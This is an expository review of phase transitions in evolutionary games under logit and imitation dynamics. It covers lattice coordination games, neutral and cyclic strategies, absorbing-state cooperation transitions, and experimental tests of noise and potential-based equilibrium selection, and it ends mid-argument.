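The critical noise of the coordination game on the square lattice is 1/(4 ln(1 + √q)), which follows from an exact symmetry between high and low noise.

| Strategies | Critical noise, well mixed | Critical noise, square lattice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500, continuous | 0.284, continuous |
| 3 | 0.361, jump | 0.249, continuous |
| 4 | 0.303, jump | 0.228, continuous |
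| 5 | 0.271, jump | 0.213, jump |
| 10 | 0.202, jump | 0.175, jump |

Where the transition is continuous, the same symmetry gives the proportion of neighbouring pairs that match at the critical noise, ½(1 + 1/√q). With three strategies this is 79 per cent, although no strategy leads in the population as a whole. In a well-mixed population, only 33 per cent of pairs match when the strategies are evenly split, and the jump raises this to 50 per cent. Players on the lattice get most of the benefit of agreement from patches where one strategy leads. These patches grow as noise falls, and once they reach the size of the whole population, an overall leader gradually emerges.

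A continuous transition on a lattice can still be very steep. Szabó and Borsos quote the exact solution for two formats on a square lattice. When noise is one per cent below the critical value, the population splits 84 to 16, compared with 59 to 41 in the well-mixed case. At a tenth of a per cent below, the lattice population still splits 76 to 24. An observer with coarse data could easily mistake the lattice transition for a jump.

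Qian, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Equivalent-neighbor Potts models in two dimensions*, simulated lattices on which each player interacts equally with z others nearby. The transition becomes discontinuous near z = 80 with three strategies and above z = 16 with four. *Change in the Order of a Phase Transition* (2025) cites a rigorous proof that the transition with three strategies is discontinuous on a square lattice if the range of interaction is finite but large enough. So with three strategies, the well-mixed calculation is a fair guide to people with a hundred contacts each but a poor one to people with ten.

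### Strategies that earn nothing

*Extension of a spatial evolutionary coordination game with neutral options* (Szabó and Király, 2016) adds n − 2 neutral strategies to a game with two coordinating strategies. When both players use coordinating strategies, each gets 1 if the strategies match and −1 if they don't. If either player uses a neutral strategy, both get 0.

The simulations used lattices with 300 to 1,000 players per side and ran for tens of thousands of revisions per player, with larger lattices and longer runs near the transitions. The transition was continuous up to n = 27 strategies, 25 of them neutral, and discontinuous above that. The well-mixed calculation predicts a jump above n = 6, and a better approximation, which tracks neighbouring pairs, predicts one above n = 10.

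Neutral strategies cause a jump because they add to the entropy of the disordered state and hardly anything to that of the ordered one. If everybody uses the same coordinating strategy, the potential per player is 1/2 and the entropy is zero. If all n strategies are equally common and randomly placed, the potential is zero and the entropy is ln n. The two states have the same free energy when

T = 1/(2 ln n),

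or 2/ln n in the units of Szabó and Király. The formula is meant for large n, where the population switches from almost complete agreement to almost complete disorder. It gives 0.109 for a hundred strategies and 0.080 for five hundred, and the simulations agree with both values to within their error.

A separate calculation also supports the threshold of 27. Under the logit rule, the n − 2 options with a payoff of zero have a combined weight of n − 2, the same as a single option with a payoff of T ln(n − 2). Király uses this equivalence to turn the game into the Blume–Capel model of a magnet whose spins can point up, point down or be absent. Physicists had already located the point where the transition in that model changes from continuous to discontinuous, which corresponds to n ≈ 27.4. Király later studied the magnet in the form of this game in *A tensor renormalization group analysis of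 the Blume–Capel model* (2023).

A subsidy or a fee can move the threshold. In *Evolutionary games with coordination and self-dependent interactions*, Király and Szabó (2017) gave both coordinating strategies a bonus h, regardless of what the neighbours do; a negative h acts as a fee. A large enough bonus makes the transition continuous for any n, a lower one makes it discontinuous, and below h = −1/2 there is no transition. At h = −0.6, two players who match still get 0.4 each, more than they would get from a neutral strategy. Yet careful players stay neutral, because a player who switches to coordinating when nobody else does loses 0.6. As in the stag hunt, the potential and the average payoff favour different outcomes.

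Whether the transition jumps depends on the payoffs as well as the number of strategies. In *Evolutionary games combining two or three pair coordinations on a square lattice*, Király and Szabó (2017) divided the strategies into pairs. A player earns 1 for matching a neighbour's strategy, −1 for meeting the other strategy in the same pair, and 0 for meeting a strategy from a different pair. With two pairs, the game is equivalent to two separate yes-or-no choices, each worth 1/2 if neighbours agree and −1/2 if they differ, so it behaves like two independent Ising models and its transition is continuous. The transition is also continuous with three pairs, whereas the Potts game with six strategies jumps on the same lattice.

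### When the lower-paying convention wins

On the lattice, a jump can also occur between two kinds of agreement. *Entropy Affects the Competition of Ordered Phases* (Király and Szabó, 2018) combines an Ising game with a three-state Potts game. When two players both use strategies from the pair (1 and 2), each gets 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. When both use strategies from the trio (3, 4 and 5), each gets α for a match and −α/2 for a mismatch. When one uses a strategy from the pair and the other uses one from the trio, both get 0.

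With α = 1.01, agreement on one of the trio gives a payoff 1 per cent higher than agreement on one of the pair, and the trio prevails at low noise. When the noise rises to T ≈ 0.243, the population jumps to a state in which one of the pair leads. The average payoff falls at this jump, although every player is still trying to raise her own. The lead then shrinks continuously, reaching zero at T ≈ 0.263.

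The pair wins at intermediate noise because more of the possible mistakes in its phase lead to small losses. When everybody uses strategy 1, a player who switches to any of the trio loses 1, and one who switches to strategy 2 loses 2. When everybody uses strategy 3, two of the possible switches lose 1.01 and the other two lose about 1.5. The pair's phase therefore has three mistakes with small losses, compared with two in the trio's, so it has more configurations close to full agreement. Perfect agreement on the trio gives a potential per player only 0.005 higher. At the switching point, isolated mistakes offset about two thirds of that difference, and mistakes in adjacent places offset the rest.

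Even at α = 1, where perfect agreement gives the same payoff in both phases, the pair's phase is the stable one. Its players get lower payoffs at any positive noise because they make more mistakes. Király and Szabó compare this to the tragedy of the commons, and Király calls it an entropic social trap. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no player gains at another's expense, since two interacting players always get the same payoff. The loss comes entirely from the pair's phase having more ways to be slightly disordered.

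The effect occurs only when the pair and the trio are nearly evenly matched. In the well-mixed approximation, the pair's phase survives until α reaches about 1.13. On the lattice, it has already disappeared at α = 1.02, where the trio's phase changes directly to disorder. This change to disorder is continuous in the simulations but is a jump in the well-mixed approximation. In this game, neighbour interactions therefore remove the jump from order to disorder but keep the jump between the two ordered phases.

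Finding the switching point required long simulations of up to a million revisions per player, on lattices with up to 3,000 players per side. A population that starts in agreement on the wrong strategy can stay there for the whole run, so Király and Szabó also started from random configurations. The pair's strategies gained ground first on both sides of the switching point, but below it patches of the trio's strategies later took over, so an early lead did not reliably predict the outcome.

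Király (2024), in *A Tensor Renormalization Group Analysis of an Evolutionary Game*, checked the results without random sampling. The method writes the partition function as a network of small arrays of numbers and repeatedly merges neighbouring arrays, keeping only the parts that contribute most. It gave the same three patterns: one continuous transition from the pair's phase, one from the trio's phase, or a jump from trio to pair followed by a continuous transition to disorder. The results generally agree with the simulations in their numbers too. (One sentence of the abstract has rising noise switch the population from pair to trio, which contradicts the order of the transitions given in the same abstract.)

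### How a better convention spreads

A large well-mixed population can keep a worse convention almost indefinitely, but on a lattice a better one can take over once a small cluster of neighbours happens to switch to it. Physicists call the formation of such a cluster nucleation, and Szabó and Fáth point out that it occurs in potential games as it does in the equivalent Ising-type models.

Suppose everyone on a square lattice uses format B, T = 0.1, and payoffs are averaged over a player's four neighbours, with 2 for a match on A and 1 for a match on B. The first player to switch to A loses 1. A neighbour who follows loses only 1/4, since she gains 2/4 from one match on A and gives up 3/4 from three matches on B. A third player who joins them to form an L also loses 1/4. The player who would complete the square now has two neighbours on each format, so she gains 1/2 by switching. This square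 of four players is much more likely to grow than to shrink.

Three players have to act against their own interest, whether the lattice has a hundred players or a million. In a well-mixed population, a third of the players would have to.

A seed can form anywhere, so a lasting one appears sooner on a larger lattice. The logit probabilities give an estimate of roughly ten thousand revisions per player before this happens among a hundred players, and roughly one revision per player among a million. The patches that grow from these seeds then cover the larger lattice within a few hundred revisions per player.

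The advantage of the lattice shrinks if the new format is only slightly better. When a match on A pays a, a square patch with l players on each side changes the potential by

(a − 1)l²/2 − (a + 1)l/2.

The gain grows with the area of the patch and the loss with its perimeter, so small patches tend to shrink and large ones tend to grow. With a = 1.1, the change from shrinking to growing happens at about ten players per side. At T = 0.1, the probability of a patch that size at any given place is around 10⁻²⁴, so a lattice population can also switch late.

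Szabó and Király found such hysteresis in the game with neutral strategies whenever its transition was discontinuous. With fifty strategies, they started one simulation from full agreement at T = 0.13, just above the critical noise. Patches of players with neutral strategies formed, and those that were large enough spread outwards at a constant speed. Close to the critical noise, large enough patches took so long to form that the transition was hard to locate. They suggest starting with large regions of each phase and measuring which one advances.

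The boundary moves mainly at its steps, where a player has two neighbours in the agreeing region and two in the neutral one. Under the logit rule, the agreed strategy has weight exp(1/(2T)) for this player, and the neutral strategies have a combined weight of n − 2. These weights are equal at T = 1/(2 ln(n − 2)), which is 0.129 for fifty strategies. This estimate uses only the choices of players at the boundary, but it is nearly the same as the estimate from comparing free energies.

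Below the critical noise, seeds of both coordinating strategies form and grow until they meet. Players on opposite sides of a boundary would lose 1 from each mismatch, so at moderately low noise a one-player-thick layer of neutral players forms between the two regions. Király estimates that, with fifty strategies, these layers last above T ≈ 0.065 and retreat to the corners of the regions at lower T. Local seeds thus get the population out of disorder quickly, and one strategy usually takes over in the end, but sometimes two wide stripes remain for a very long time.

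### Random links

On a ring, where each player has one neighbour on either side, players choosing between two formats never reach lasting agreement at positive noise. The penalty for a boundary between two regions is the same however long the regions are, so chance always creates more boundaries. Szabó and Borsos describe studies of a ring with first- and second-neighbour interactions, in which randomly rewiring a small fraction of the links was enough to produce agreement below a positive critical noise. The transition was of the same type as in a well-mixed population.

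Random links also lower the threshold for neutral strategies. If each player's four neighbours are drawn at random from the whole population, the network has hardly any short loops, and the pair approximation becomes exact as the population grows. The jump then appears above 10 strategies, compared with 27 on the square lattice.

Networks with a few extremely well-connected players can behave differently. Szabó and Borsos report that if payoffs add up over all neighbours and the number of links varies widely enough between players, the critical noise for two formats grows with the logarithm of the population size. An infinite population on such a network would stay in agreement at any noise level, so the transition exists only in finite populations.

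Random links can also remove the speed advantage of local seeds. On a random network where each player has four neighbours, a player next to a small patch of A users nearly always has just one neighbour in it. If A is twice as good as B, she still loses 1/4 by joining, and the patch has no L-shaped corner where the next player would gain. The potential keeps falling as the patch grows, until the patch contains a sizeable fraction of the population, so at low noise the waiting time again rises exponentially with the number of players. Format A can spread from a small seed on such a network only if it is more than three times as good as B.

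## What happens to sudden transitions when there is no potential?

Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Ann wins 1 from Bob if their coins match, and Bob wins 1 from Ann if they differ. In every configuration, the losing player would gain 2 by turning over their coin. Under the logit rule, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four configurations, just as if both tossed their coins at random. The game's effect is visible only in the order of the moves. A cycle through the four configurations in which each player gains by moving is exp(8/T) times as probable as the same cycle in reverse.

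Szabó and Borsos measure such circulation by entropy production. For each pair of opposite transitions, they multiply the difference between the two frequencies by the logarithm of their ratio, and add up the results. The sum is zero under detailed balance and positive otherwise.

Detailed balance lets us work out the relative probability of two configurations from the moves between them. Without it, the probability of each configuration depends on all the transition rates in the system, so we cannot write down a free energy in advance and compare its valleys. We have to solve or simulate the dynamics instead. The choice of revision rule also matters more. Under detailed balance, the Metropolis and Glauber rules lead to the same Gibbs distribution, but according to *Macroscopic Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2023), the critical coupling of a Potts model driven around a cycle depends on the type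 of transition rates.

Sudden transitions can still occur without a potential. *On logit dynamics in population games* proves that strict Nash equilibria are stable at low noise in any population game. Only one stable state remains at high noise, so a game with several strict equilibria must lose stable states as noise rises, and a population in a state that disappears must move elsewhere. Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, found that in games with three strategies, steady states can appear or disappear, and the strategy shares can begin to cycle indefinitely.

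### Three formats with a weak cycle

Suppose two players who use the same file format still get 1 each, but format 1 now beats format 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, with the winner gaining ε and the loser losing ε. In a well-mixed population under the logit rule, the even split still becomes unstable at the noise level T = 1/3, as it does without the cycle. But a small deviation now spirals outwards, so the shares of the three formats start to rise and fall in turn.

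Solving the equations for the shares shows that the jump still occurs when the cycle is weak. For ε below about 0.12, states with a clear leader already exist at T = 1/3, and the population jumps to one of them when noise falls a little further. At T = 0.25, these states exist for ε up to about 0.27, and as noise approaches zero, they exist for any ε below 1. When the cycle is stronger than these limits, no format can keep the lead.

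A strong enough drive can remove the jump. *Dissipation enables robust extensive scaling of multipartite correlations* (2024) studies the same three-state model with a constant drive from each state to the next instead of cyclic payoffs. As noise falls, the model goes through two continuous transitions, first from the even split to rotation and then to three stable states, each with a leader.

Ordering is far more fragile on a square lattice. In *Three-state Potts model in combination with the rock-scissors-paper game*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Ravasz simulated the game with ε = 0.1. A revising player compares her strategy with another chosen at random and switches with the probability given by Glauber's rule. Without the cycle, one strategy becomes more common than the others once T falls below about 0.249, and its lead grows continuously from zero. With the cycle, lattices with 50 or 100 players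 per side still seemed to order, but the three strategies stayed equally common on a lattice with 500 per side.

The small lattices were misleading because one strategy filled the whole lattice until another replaced it. Szolnoki and colleagues measured the lead of whichever strategy was ahead, which stays large even if the leading strategy keeps changing.

On a lattice, even a slight cyclic advantage lets one strategy's region advance into another's across their shared boundary. Where three regions meet, the moving boundaries form rotating spirals that prevent any region from taking over. At T ≈ 0.19, the typical region size grew as 1/ε as the cycle weakened, but a sufficiently large lattice still has no overall leader. A well-mixed population has no boundaries, and a strategy that beats the leader is held back because it is rare.

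The transition in this result was already continuous without the cycle, so the result does not show how a weak cycle affects a discontinuous transition on a lattice. The complete loss of order also depends on the three strategies being equally good. Szabó and Borsos report that if one strategy has a bonus, a sufficiently weak cycle cannot prevent order at low noise.

With two strategies, order can survive a cyclic part even without a bonus. Suppose two types of players occupy the black and white squares of a chessboard and play a hawk-dove game, in which each player does best by differing from her neighbours. When two doves meet, either gains 0.4 by switching, and when two hawks meet, either gains 0.3. Adding a cyclic part, with matching-pennies payoffs of ±ε, changes these gains by up to 2ε, so no preference reverses while ε is below half the smaller gain, here 0.15. Below this threshold,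 entropy production disappears as noise goes to zero, because the ordered arrangement blocks the circulation, while above it entropy production grows without limit. If the two gains are equal, the continuous transition of the Ising model survives below the threshold, at a lower critical noise. If they differ, the cyclic part favours one chessboard arrangement over its mirror image, as a magnetic field would.

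A sudden transition can also occur between two patterns of circulation. *Cycling and spiral-wave modes in an active cyclic Potts model* (Noguchi, van Wijland and Fournier, 2023) studies a square lattice in which a constant push h drives each site around a cycle of states. When the push is weak, one state fills the lattice until a patch of the next state forms and takes over. When it is strong, spirals form. A lattice with 128 sites per side switches back and forth between the two patterns over a range of h. With 256 sites per side, it changes abruptly to spirals as h rises and does not change back when h falls.

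In a larger lattice, patches form more often and take longer to spread, so new ones appear before the old ones have finished spreading. This makes the transition sharper but also lowers the threshold, apparently towards zero. In an infinite lattice there might be only spirals. The jump would then exist only at finite sizes, unlike an ordinary phase transition, which is truly sharp only in an infinite system.

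### What a nearby potential game guarantees

If a game is almost a potential game, its long-run distribution should be almost a Gibbs distribution. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, prove a version of this. Let δ be the largest difference between the two games in what any player gains by a single switch, and let h be the number of configurations. Under the logit rule, the probability of any configuration then differs from its Gibbs value by at most

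δ(h − 1)/T.

In the proof, changing the gains by δ changes each switching probability by a factor of at most exp(2δ/T). The long-run probability of a configuration is proportional to a sum over trees, each with h − 1 transitions that lead from every other configuration to this one. Each tree contributes the product of its switching probabilities, so that factor can compound up to h − 1 times.

For two players with three strategies at T = 0.25, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 if δ is below 0.0003. Ten players have 59,049 configurations, and the same guarantee requires δ below 4 × 10⁻⁸. As the noise approaches zero, the bound becomes uninformative for any fixed δ. However, Candogan and colleagues show that the stochastically stable configurations still have a potential within 4δ(h − 1) of the maximum.

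These are worst-case bounds, and many games will stay much closer to the Gibbs distribution than they guarantee. But a phase transition requires the population to grow while the payoffs stay fixed, and in that limit the bounds give no information. In the cyclic format game, the same small ε leaves order intact in a well-mixed population but destroys it on a large lattice.

### Transitions into states that nobody can leave

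Detailed balance can also fail because of the revision rule rather than the payoffs. Under pure imitation, full defection is an absorbing state, so the long-run distribution of a finite population shows no transition. Researchers instead use the quasi-stationary distribution, which describes the population before absorption.

Under the logit rule, as in a magnet, noise is present in every state. Players sometimes make mistakes, so a patch of the other strategy can always form. In *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, Villegas and Meloni (2026) find that under imitation the fluctuations shrink as the square root of the share of cooperators and vanish when there are none. A population made up entirely of defectors therefore never reaches a cooperative state, however stable that state may be.

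Cooperation can die out gradually or suddenly. Gradual transitions typically behave like directed percolation, a model of liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction, rather than like the Ising model. Villegas and Meloni set the payoff to its critical value and started triangular lattices with a single cooperator. The probability that cooperation survived until time t fell roughly as t^−0.45, as directed percolation predicts, whether players met in pairs or in threes.

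*Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-documented example of a sudden transition. A thousand players each play about twenty games, some with two players and some with three. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5. But in a three-player game where exactly one of the other two cooperates, a player gets 2.5 more by cooperating than by defecting. Players add up their payoffs and imitate each other according to the Fermi rule. The control parameter is the proportion of games with three players.

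When fewer than a third of the games have three players, the only stable state is full defection. At one third, a second stable state appears in which half the population cooperates. When half the games have three players, this state has 79 per cent cooperators by the paper's formula, but a population reaches it only if at least 21 per cent cooperate at the start. Two results support a discontinuity. In the equation for a well-mixed population, the cooperative state first appears well away from zero cooperation, together with an unstable state. In the simulations, the quasi-stationary distribution has a separate second peak where the equation predicts the cooperative state.

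In a well-mixed population, these payoffs have a potential, as in every game with two strategies. Detailed balance fails because extinction is irreversible.

Civilini and colleagues attributed the jump to group interactions. Villegas and Meloni show that groups are not needed. When cooperators are rare, their share ρ changes at the rate

g₁ρ + g₂ρ² − g₃ρ³,

and three-player games merely alter the three coefficients. Cooperation appears continuously if g₂ is negative and suddenly if g₂ is positive, which means that cooperators help one another to spread. To produce the same coefficients without groups, they let an encounter between two cooperators leave a short-lived memory that can later recruit a defector, along with two other kinds of memory that work against cooperation. No event involves more than two participants. Simulations with 20,000 players gave the same jump and the same critical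 mass as the group game.

How groups overlap can still affect the transition. *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* (2026) compares randomly arranged groups with a nested arrangement, in which the members of every group also interact in all its smaller subgroups. The random arrangement has two clearly separate outcomes, while the nested one has many metastable outcomes in between. A jump between two states in a well-mixed calculation may therefore become a broad scatter of results in a real network.

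### Neighbours who change their minds together

In *Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026), players revise their strategies jointly. They stand on a ring and play a prisoner's dilemma with each of their two neighbours, using the same strategy in both games. In each game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, which is greater than c.

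At each step, one randomly chosen player revises her strategy. With probability 1 − p she decides alone and defects, because defecting is always her best response. With probability p, the propensity to collaborate, she and a random neighbour look for a joint change that makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off.

If two neighbouring defectors both start to cooperate, each gains b from the other and loses c for each of its two neighbours, a net change of b − 2c regardless of what the outer neighbours do. Collaborating defectors therefore become cooperators when b is above 2c, and collaborating cooperators become defectors when b is below 2c. A mixed pair never changes, because the defector would lose by any change. Above the threshold, players start cooperating in pairs but stop one at a time. Neither move has a direct reverse, so detailed balance fails.

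Das Bairagya and colleagues simulated rings of 100 players, half of them cooperators at first, with 500 runs for each of 10,000 combinations of b and p. For b up to 2c and p below 1, everybody ended up defecting, which is an absorbing state. Above 2c, cooperation persisted at a level that depends on p but not on b:

x = [7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²)] / (2(4p + 1)).

As b passes 2c, the share of cooperators therefore jumps from zero to one half at p = 0.5, and to 73 per cent at p = 0.9. The simulations and the equations both show this discontinuity. It arises because the list of acceptable joint moves changes at b = 2c, not because many players interact, so it occurs in a ring of any size, like the rise of spite in the ultimatum game.

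The continuous transition that the paper reports when b is above 2c and p rises from zero is similar. When everyone defects, a revision creates two cooperators with probability p, and each defects again at her next solo revision. For small p, the share of cooperators is therefore about 2p in both short and long rings. The curve of this share against p has a corner at p = 0 only because p cannot be negative.

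On other networks, the threshold for two neighbouring defectors is b = lc, where l is the number of neighbours of the better-connected defector. If the number of neighbours varies across the network, different pairs begin to cooperate at different values of b, so one would expect several smaller steps instead of one large jump. Larger coalitions can lower the threshold. If everyone on the ring could switch together, any b above c would be enough.

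### Why pairs are enough and averages are not

In a large ring with b above 2c, the share x of cooperators changes at exactly the rate

2p P(DD) − (1 − p)x,

where P(DD) is the probability that two neighbours both defect. The difficulty is to find P(DD). Mean-field theory treats neighbours as independent and uses (1 − x)². The pair approximation gives neighbouring pairs an equation of their own, and assumes independence only for players further apart, once the strategies between them are known.

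| Propensity to collaborate p | Share of cooperators, mean field | Share of cooperators, pair approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The two methods differ when collaboration is frequent, because joint revision converts pairs of defectors and leaves single defectors between cooperators. A single defector cannot be converted because it has no defecting neighbour to collaborate with. At p = 0.9, both players defect in about 4 per cent of neighbouring pairs, compared with 7.6 per cent if neighbours were independent. Mean-field theory therefore includes conversions that cannot happen, and predicts that nearly everyone cooperates as p approaches 1. The pair approximation stayed within one standard deviation of the simulation average at every value of p.

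At p = 1, nobody revises alone, and the ring freezes in an arrangement where no two defectors are neighbours. The final share of cooperators then depends on the starting arrangement.

### A jump in wealth

In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2026), the quantity that jumps is not a strategy frequency. Players on a ring begin with equal wealth. A cooperator pays c to give a neighbour a benefit of 1, both in units of one per cent of the poorer player's wealth. Players revise their strategies in random order, and each copies one of her neighbours with a probability that rises exponentially with β times that neighbour's payoff relative to her own wealth. The control parameter is the cost-benefit ratio c.

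If wealth did not matter, a block of cooperators would expand for c below 1/2 and shrink for c above it. With wealth included and β = 100, cooperators win up to c ≈ 0.695. Their wealth multiplies while they cooperate with one another, so a cooperator at the edge of the block becomes richer than the neighboring defector. The order parameter is the ratio r between these two players' wealths.

When defectors advance at a steady speed v, measured in players per round, this ratio settles at

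r = [1 + 0.08(1 − c)]^(1/v).

A slower advance gives cooperators more time to grow rich, and a larger wealth ratio slows the advance further. Above a critical value of c ≈ 0.695, the equation has one stable and one unstable solution. The two meet at the critical value, where r ≈ 1.28. Below it there is no solution, and the boundary stalls and wanders back and forth while r keeps growing. At r ≈ 1.64, the cooperators start to gain ground.

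The ratio therefore jumps from 1.28 to 1.64 as c falls past the critical value. The evidence is that the steady solution disappears and that simulations of 4,000 players follow the predicted values on both sides of the critical value. Each run ends in one of two absorbing states, with everybody cooperating or everybody defecting. The strategy shares thus also change abruptly with c, although the exact point of change depends on the length of the ring.

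Noise helps cooperation here. Lee and colleagues find that the critical c is only about 0.53 without noise, and that noise raises this value by slowing the boundary and letting it return to the same places more often. On a square lattice, noise also breaks up blocks of cooperators, and the critical c is highest at an intermediate noise level.

### Players who want to be satisfied

*Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) models a well-mixed population in which each player compares her payoff with a fixed aspiration level instead of comparing strategies. She switches strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(s/θ)), where s is a scaled measure of how far her payoff exceeds the aspiration level and the noise θ is the control parameter.

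In one of their examples, meeting a player with the same strategy gives a payoff 1 above the aspiration level, and meeting a player with the other strategy gives a payoff 2 below it. At low noise, three states are stable. In two of them, nearly everybody uses the same strategy and is satisfied. In the third, half the population cooperates and everybody is dissatisfied, so players switch constantly in both directions and the shares stay equal. At θ ≈ 0.18, the first two states disappear and the share of the rarer strategy jumps from about 19 to 50 per cent. The rate equation predicts this jump, because each of the two states merges with an unstable one, and simulations of 10,000 players agree.

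One can construct a free energy for this model afterwards. As with imitation, the long-run distribution is the product of the ratios of upward to downward rates. In the same example, the even split is the most probable state above θ ≈ 0.167, and the states near agreement are metastable between that value and 0.18. However, the calculation needs the complete switching rates, not just the payoffs.

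Without noise, satisfied players never move, and many mixtures of strategies become absorbing. With a little noise, a population can leave these mixtures, but doing so can take a very long time. In a prisoner's dilemma at θ = 0.02, the level of cooperation still depended on the starting share after about 200 revisions per player, but not in much longer runs. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues consider 200 revisions comparable to the length of a typical experiment with people.

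## Have such jumps been observed in experiments?

In experiments, groups of twenty to thirty people have switched abruptly from one convention to another, and groups of four have played the same game differently depending on what they had played before. In the logit models, such behaviour arises because players make an error less often the more payoff it loses them, and because a potential determines which state the population favours. Experimenters have tested both assumptions, but only in small groups.

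### Do people avoid costly mistakes?

In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) found that 96 per cent of choices were best responses to what others had just done. Deviations were rarer when they cost more, as the logit rule requires, although some people deviated more than others.

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, estimated the noise level in a similar experiment. Twenty people were linked by computer in a ring, each with two neighbours on either side. In each of 150 rounds, everybody chose red or blue at the same time and earned one unit for every neighbour with the same colour. Every second player also got a bonus P for choosing red, and the others got it for choosing blue. Across this experiment and a second one with a different network, the logit rule fitted best at β = 1.5 per unit, with a standard error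 of 0.02. That is a noise level of T ≈ 0.67 units, or 1.33 Swiss francs at the rate the players were earning. At this level, players choose the worse colour 18 per cent of the time when it costs them one unit, and 1 per cent of the time when it costs them three.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, came to a different conclusion. They ran twelve sessions of 200 rounds, each with twenty students in a well-mixed population. Everybody gained from using the same action as others, but group A preferred to coordinate on action a and group B on action b. More than 92 per cent of choices were best responses. Errors became rarer as the payoff of the best response rose, but their frequency did not depend on the payoff of the error itself. Under the logit rule, both payoffs should have an effect, because only the difference between them matters.

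These two effects are hard to separate in this game because the number of other people who use *a* determines both payoffs, and within each group one payoff rises whenever the other falls. So when the best response has a higher payoff, an error usually loses more.

The persistence of errors is stronger evidence against the logit rule, under which a player's last choice has no influence on their next one. Players who had deviated in one round deviated again in the next about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the time after a best response. In exit surveys, some students said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current convention.

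Lim and Neary also found that people deviated mainly towards the action their own group preferred. In the first of three versions of the game, when a was the best response for everybody, group B deviated 21 per cent of the time and group A only 2 per cent. The logit rule accounts for part of this gap. If everybody else uses a, deviating lowers the payoff of a group A member by 0.57 but that of a group B member by only 0.33. A noise level that fits group A's errors would give group B an error rate of about 10 per cent, roughly half the observed rate.

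The noise level also varies. Errors became less frequent over the 200 rounds. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that people coordinate more often when the experimenter draws the payoffs of their games from a narrower range. The noise in one game can therefore depend on which other games a person has been playing, and a fixed T does not capture this dependence.

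*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports that players were more likely to change strategy the more the best-paid user of the other strategy had earned. This resembles the Fermi rule for imitation. But players also switched when all four of their neighbours already shared their strategy, so there was nobody to copy. Such switches became rarer over time but remained frequent. Formulas that assume rare mutations are therefore a poor guide to how people behave in experiments of this length.

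### Does the potential predict where people settle?

In the minimum-effort game, N players each choose an effort level e_i, and player i's payoff is

a·min(e_1, …, e_N) − b·e_i,

with a greater than b. The game describes a team whose output depends on its least diligent member. Any effort level that everybody shares is a Nash equilibrium. A player who works harder than the rest pays b per unit of extra effort and gains nothing, and one who works less saves b but loses a. Everybody earns most when all choose the highest level.

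When one player changes her effort, the costs of the others stay the same, so the game has the potential

V = a·min(e_1, …, e_N) − b·(e_1 + … + e_N).

When all N players choose the same effort e, the potential is (a − Nb)e, because it includes the benefit once but the costs of all N players. Its maximum therefore switches from the highest possible effort to the lowest when a falls below Nb, even though high effort remains the best outcome for everybody until a falls to b.

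The results of the best-known experiment on this game (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) fit this threshold. Its groups of 14 to 16 people played with Nb/a equal to either zero or about seven, as Goeree and Holt (2005) point out in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. By the last round, 96 per cent of players chose the highest effort when effort was free (Nb/a = 0), and over three quarters chose the lowest when it was not. Other players played in randomly matched pairs with Nb/a exactly 1, where the potential favours no effort level, and their choices varied widely.

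Goeree and Holt then chose costs closer to the threshold, one on each side. In six sessions of ten students, randomly matched pairs chose efforts between 110 and 170 for ten periods. With a = 1, the threshold for a pair is b = 1/2, and the cost was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in the others. Average effort started near the middle of the range at both costs. By the fifth period the sessions had clearly separated, with higher effort where the cost was lower. The Nash equilibria and best responses are the same at both costs, so theories in which players simply imitate or respond to the previous period predict no difference.

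The ring experiment of Mäs and Helbing provides another test, because its potential is the number of matching links plus the bonuses. If all twenty players choose the same colour, all 40 links match and ten players get their bonus, so the potential is 40 + 10P. If everybody chooses their own favourite, only 20 links match but all twenty players get the bonus, so it is 20 + 20P. Agreement therefore has the higher potential when P is below 2. Most players began with their favourite colour. With P = 1, all three groups soon agreed on one colour, and with P = 3, all three kept to their favourites. The result for P = 1 is more informative because the players left their starting pattern.

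Other experiments contradict the potential. Lim and Neary's game has one, because each additional user of a raises everybody's gain from choosing a by the same amount. It is higher when everybody uses b than when everybody uses a, by 0.76, 0.72 and 0.30 in the three versions. Yet the populations eventually settled on a in the second and third versions. (Lim and Neary list a as the logit prediction for the second version, which this calculation does not support.)

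Two hundred rounds may have been too few. Suppose that in the third version each group uses its favourite. If one member of group B switches to *a*, then *a* becomes the best choice for the rest of that group, but seven members of group A would have to switch to *b* before the rest followed. The population can therefore easily agree on *a* and stay there for a long time, although agreement on *b* has the higher potential.

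That explanation is less convincing for the results in *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*. Experienced players coordinated on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even though the other equilibrium was risk-dominant and so had the higher potential. Their reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

### Why a sharp preference is not a phase transition

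Even a perfect match with the threshold a = Nb would not demonstrate a phase transition. Suppose there are only two effort levels, one unit apart, with a = 1. Under the Gibbs distribution, the odds that everybody chooses the higher level are

exp(1/T) to (1 + exp(b/T))^N − 1.

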